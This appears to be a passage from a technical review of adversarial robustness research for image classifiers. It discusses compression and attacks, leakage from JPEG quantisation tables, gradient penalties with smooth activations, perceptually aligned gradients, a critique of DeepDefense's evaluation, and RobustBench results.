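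No quantisation table can help if the attacker alters the image after compression. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks made before and after ordinary JPEG compression on CIFAR-100. FGSM reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.26% to 23.38%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.86%. When the attack came after compression, accuracy was 8.46%.

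Evans and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies attacks, but their other results show a much smaller effect. When they compared attacks with equal budgets, at four budget levels, attacking compressed images lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points more than attacking uncompressed ones, and the compression itself may account for some of that difference.

### What a quantisation table reveals

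A gradient-based quantisation table is hard to keep secret. Every JPEG file contains a copy of its table, so anyone who obtains one compressed picture can read it. Hewlett Packard's patent also describes sending the table to the cameras.

The steps are inversely proportional to the gradients, so an outsider can recover the gradients' relative sizes by taking the reciprocals of the steps. In the running example, the reciprocals of the three steps are in the ratio 4:2:1, the same as the absolute weights 2, 1 and 0.5. The fourth value was dropped, which suggests that its weight is close to zero. For a linear classifier, the table reveals everything about the weights except their signs and overall scale.

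The quantisation table reveals far less for a deep network. According to *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification* (2023), a colour JPEG can use three tables, or 192 numbers. An input gradient for a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an attacker who receives gradients gets a new set with every query. The table also averages over images and positions and discards all signs. Some of its entries may not reflect the gradient, because GRACE limits the step for a weak coefficient by the coefficient's size.

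One such table therefore contains far too little information to copy a deep network or to work out whether a particular image was in its training data. An attacker could still use it to choose which frequencies to concentrate on in a black-box attack, and might infer from a new table that the operator has changed the model. These clues may be weak, though, since Zheng and colleagues found that a table trained for one network usually worked well for another.

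The risk grows if outsiders can obtain many tables. In Hewlett Packard's design, the camera sends the probe images and the server returns its measurements. Someone who controls a camera could send copies of a single image, so that the average describes only that image, then do the same with other images. Each round would reveal the size of the gradient at each frequency, but not its sign or position.

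Systems that adapt to each frame reveal more about the network. STAC chooses one of 16 tables for every region of 24 by 24 pixels, or about 14,600 bits for a frame of 2048 by 1024 pixels. These choices form a coarse map of where the network is sensitive, similar to a saliency map. An operator could limit the leakage by choosing the probe images itself, updating the table rarely and using one table for several networks.

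## Gradient penalties on smooth networks, from 2024

In 2019, gradient penalties needed less computation than adversarial training but protected networks much less at the usual perturbation budgets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) showed that most of this gap in protection disappears on ImageNet if the network's activation functions are smooth.

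### An L1 penalty on unaltered images

Their training loss is

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. By the dual-norm rule, (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the largest first-order rise in loss within the budget, so training gives this rise 1.5 times as much weight as the loss itself. The penalty uses double backpropagation, and the network never trains on an attacked image.

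The main test used Swin-B, a mid-sized Swin transformer (an image network built from attention layers) pretrained on ImageNet. The adversarial training used for comparison took three PGD steps per batch. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
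| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy against perturbations of 4/255 and took 63% as long per batch. The two methods nearly tied at smaller perturbations, but that comparison may favor the penalty, because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 or 2/255 if trained for those sizes. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss's weight to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

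Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had shown that, to first order, training on FGSM examples is also an L1 gradient penalty. In practice, however, FGSM training collapsed partway through, while the explicit penalty did not. At one point the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but less than 10% under 100 steps of PGD. One likely reason is that FGSM training measures the loss only at the end of one long step, so a network can learn to classify that endpoint correctly while still misclassifying points along the way.

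Curvature seems to explain much of the remaining gap between the penalised network and the adversarially trained one. On unaltered images, the two networks had the same average gradient length (an L2 norm of 0.31) and almost the same curvature, but the penalised network's gradient and curvature grew faster as the image moved in the direction of an attack. The penalty acts only at the training images, whereas PGD training also uses points around them.

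### Why the penalty fails with ReLU

Earlier authors had worried that ReLU would interfere with gradient penalties, but they had not measured the effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with a smooth function, either GeLU or SiLU. GeLU multiplies its input a by Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, so it resembles ReLU with a rounded corner. The team briefly retrained each network to restore its accuracy, then trained some copies with the gradient penalty and others with adversarial training.

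| Activation | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, 4/255 | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points for the network trained with a gradient penalty, but by only 1 point for the adversarially trained network.

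In the running example, suppose a hidden unit subtracts 10 · max(0, b − x₁) from the logit, with b = 0.45 and x₁ = 0.5. The unit is inactive, so the logit's slope in x₁ is 2. If training raises b past 0.5, the unit becomes active and the slope jumps to 12. On either side of the jump, a small change in b does not affect the slope, so gradient descent has no information about how to avoid the jump or undo it.

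With GeLU in place of ReLU, the slope at b = 0.45 is already about 6.6, and it changes by about 0.08 for every 0.01 change in b. Gradient descent can now reduce the network's sensitivity by lowering b. The penalty also reflects the steep region just below x₁ = 0.45, which it could not do with ReLU.

The low clean accuracy of the penalised ReLU network suggests that optimisation is the main problem. If the only problem were steep regions between the training images, the network should have stayed accurate on unaltered images and failed only under attack. Etmann had argued that averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps in the penalty. That may be true of mild penalties, but averaging was evidently not enough at the strength used here.

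Even with smooth activations, training crashed when the initial learning rate was too high or when the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes to the rapidly changing gradients. These problems, rather than non-smooth activations, may explain some of the earlier disappointing results.

### Checks for gradient masking

Penalising the cross-entropy gradient could encourage gradient masking by making the network overconfident, but three of AutoAttack's four attacks do not use that gradient. The penalised Swin-B had 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, only slightly below its 54% under 100 steps of PGD, so PGD had not missed many adversarial examples.

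Other checks also suggest that the robustness is real, although an attack designed specifically for penalised networks might still reduce it. PGD examples made on the adversarially trained network left the penalised one with 63.59% accuracy, so they were weaker than the white-box attack, as expected. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08 points.

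### Gradients that follow edges

The input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, while that of a robust network looks like a faint drawing of the image. Researchers call gradients of the second kind perceptually aligned. Adversarial training is not the only method that produces them. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them in networks made robust by averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*).

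Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between gradient size and the strength of an image's edges, on logarithmic scales. It was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 for both robust ones, so an ordinary network is most sensitive in flat regions and a robust one along edges.

To test whether this pattern causes robustness, they trained a Swin-B to have it. They added a loss term for the cosine distance between a class's logit gradient and a map of the image's edges, which depends on the gradient's direction but not its size. The network reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255, or 62% of what adversarial training achieved, and 76.80% clean accuracy. They regard this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

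Their failed attempts complicate this conclusion. When they aligned a saliency map, which records only the gradient's absolute size, training succeeded but the network was not robust. The gradient followed the edges, but its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, so a network's gradient can have the right outline without the network being robust. They also tried to copy a second feature of adversarially trained networks, unusually small gradients in the green colour channel, by doubling the penalty on that channel. Both clean and robust accuracy fell slightly.

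The successful version may also have worked partly by shrinking the loss gradient. The loss gradient is a sum of the logit gradients weighted by p − y, and these weights add up to zero. The edge map is the same for every class, so if all the logit gradients matched it in both length and direction, the loss gradient would be zero. The training term does not require equal lengths, but it pushes the logit gradients towards a common direction, which makes some cancellation likely.

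### Does alignment cause robustness?

There is a simple case in which the gradient's direction matters by itself. For a linear classifier with no constant term, the logit is w · x and the L2 distance to the decision boundary is

|w · x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the input and the logit gradient w. In the running example, ‖x‖₂ is 1.12 and cos θ is 0.389, which gives the familiar distance of 0.436. Perfect alignment would increase it to 1.12. However, a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere and cannot align it with every input.

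*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested the idea on deep networks, with a different target gradient for each class. Each target pointed from the image towards a representative of the class, such as the average of the class's training images or the nearest of them. A more elaborate version took its targets from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The networks trained only on unaltered images, and the loss again used only the gradient's direction.

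The cancellation described above is less of a concern here because the targets differ between classes. The networks became substantially more robust than ordinary ones, and outperformed adversarially trained ones when data were scarce or when a vision transformer was trained from scratch. Adding the alignment term to adversarial training improved robustness by up to 2.24% against the attack used in training and up to 5.25% against others. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report, however, that the benefit was small on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset.

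Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute aligned gradients to off-manifold robustness, which means that a network responds less to changes that make an image unlike real images than to changes between realistic ones. Its gradient then points mostly along realistic changes, so it looks meaningful to people. On this account, which also covers networks trained with gradient penalties, alignment is a sign of a particular kind of robustness rather than its cause.

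The experiments show that training for alignment can make a network more robust, but alignment seems to be neither sufficient for robustness nor the most effective training target. On ImageNet, penalising the gradient's size worked much better than training for alignment.

### DeepDefense and its evaluation

In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) align the loss gradient with the input, and do the same for the features of the first few layers. They argue, correctly, that if the gradient is parallel to the input, a change at right angles to the input has no first-order effect on the loss. They set aside changes parallel to the input because, they say, these mainly strengthen or weaken existing features. But an attacker need not stay at right angles, and by the dual-norm rule, the worst L∞ attack depends on the gradient's L1 norm, not on its alignment with the input.

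The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies. APGD is AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4% | 53.2% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| APGD, aimed at particular wrong classes | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| AutoAttack, as reported | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

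These results look like gradient masking. The black-box Square Attack did more damage to DeepDefense than ordinary PGD, and PGD did little more damage than FGSM. The targeted attack reduced its accuracy from an apparent 75% to 19%, below that of the adversarially trained network. The AutoAttack row cannot be right for the same budget, because AutoAttack includes the targeted attack, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero.

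All the accuracies are also higher than they would be on the full test set, because Lin, Yeap and Kiringa attacked only images that every network had classified correctly. They mention a slight loss of clean accuracy and attribute it to the small training set. The alignment did not carry over well to new images, as the cosine fell from about 0.94 on training images to about 0.5 on test images. The evidence does not support their claim that DeepDefense is more robust than adversarial training.

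### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid differentiating with respect to the input altogether. Their starting point is that, for any one input, ReLU acts like a simple matrix. If a layer's values before ReLU are z, then

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z,

where v is a vector of length 1 that points along the negative part of z. For z = (1, −3, −4), v is (0, −0.6, −0.8) and the result is (1, 0, 0). The network's output is therefore that of a purely linear network plus a few corrections that come from the ReLU layers.

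The training method works as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record what each ReLU layer changes. In the example this is (0, 3, 4).
2. Pass each change through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. This gives a vector of changes to the logits.
3. Multiply this vector by a random number between −1 and 1 and add it to the network's actual logits.
4. Penalise the network if the result no longer agrees with its original prediction.

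Only the weights need a backward pass. To check whether the corrections are related to attacks, Johnson and Rim computed the seven corresponding directions in MNIST's 784-dimensional input space. AutoAttack fooled their undefended network on 28.0% of images. Removing these seven directions from AutoAttack's changes to the images reduced that rate to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

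The next table gives accuracies under AutoAttack. The attack budget is the L2 norm of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's L2 norm.

| Budget | No defence | New method | PGD training, 3 steps | PGD training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

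Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches three-step PGD training for budgets up to 0.02, but at that budget even the undefended network classifies 98.63% of images correctly, so there is little to defend against. The results at larger budgets are more informative. The method clearly helps there, though less than PGD training does, and the gap is wider under L∞ attacks.

The method takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, and an epoch takes about one-ninth as long as with 40-step training. Clean accuracy was 99.53%, compared with 99.48% without a defence, but almost any network does well on MNIST. Transferred attacks were weaker than white-box ones, so there is no sign of gradient masking. Johnson and Rim do not claim that the method would work on larger images.

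### Choosing training images by gradient size

Gradient norms can also help select training images. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) average the L2 norm of each training image's loss gradient over an ordinary training run. Images with a low average are typical of their class and lie far from the decision boundary. Those with a high average are atypical or mislabelled, and fitting them bends the boundary. The method, EasyCore, keeps only the images with the lowest averages. The table compares it with random subsets of the same size.

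| Data and training | Share kept | Random subset: no attack / PGD | EasyCore: no attack / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 60% | 93.3% / 49.5% | 89.6% / 56.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 60% | 73.8% / 24.5% | 72.0% / 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 60% | 78.1% / 46.3% | 79.5% / 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 60% | 47.5% / 22.4% | 50.3% / 25.5% |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial | 40% | 63.1% / 52.8% | 64.1% / 51.7% |

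The large gains with ordinary training were measured against a very weak attack, with a budget of 8/2550, which is a tenth of the usual budget and less than one grey level. With adversarial training and normal budgets, the gains on the CIFAR datasets were smaller, but clean accuracy also rose. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy fell slightly, although it had risen on smaller subsets.

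Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reach a similar conclusion using a different measure, how often the network misclassifies each image during training. Their theory uses a gradient norm, (1 − p)‖x‖, but it is the norm of the weight gradient, not the input gradient. Removing the hardest 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

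Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images but soften their labels, with softer labels for harder images, so that the network does not have to be fully confident about them. This raised robust accuracy to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. The measured gain also depends on the attack. On SVHN, the method appeared to gain 24 percentage points under PGD but only 7 under a stronger adaptive attack.

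### Current scores and the cost in accuracy

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests every model with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary ones. The last column of the table gives the average drop in clean accuracy relative to an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture.

| Data and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best ordinary model | Average loss for all robust models |
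|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

The average losses for the CIFAR datasets are approximate because Bunzel often had to use a related architecture when nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after training. The newest entry in RobustBench also dates from 2024, so the ranking may miss more recent progress.

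The penalised Swin-B is about 10.5 percentage points less robust than the ImageNet leader, partly because the leader uses the larger Swin-L. Adversarial training alone gives a robust accuracy of 59.56% on Swin-L and 56.16% on Swin-B. The penalty lowered Swin-B's clean accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 7.0 for adversarial training and 7.4 for edge alignment. The penalty therefore offers less robustness for a similar loss of clean accuracy, and its main advantage is speed.

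On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The penalty reduced clean accuracy from 89.38% to 77.74% and gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, while adversarial training gave 69.81% clean accuracy and 42.05% under AutoAttack. The penalty balances clean and robust accuracy better here, but the adversarial training baseline is weak. Lee and colleagues' plain PGD training, on a larger network, reached 87.19% clean accuracy and 51.80% under a different strong attack, and both figures are well below those of the RobustBench leader.
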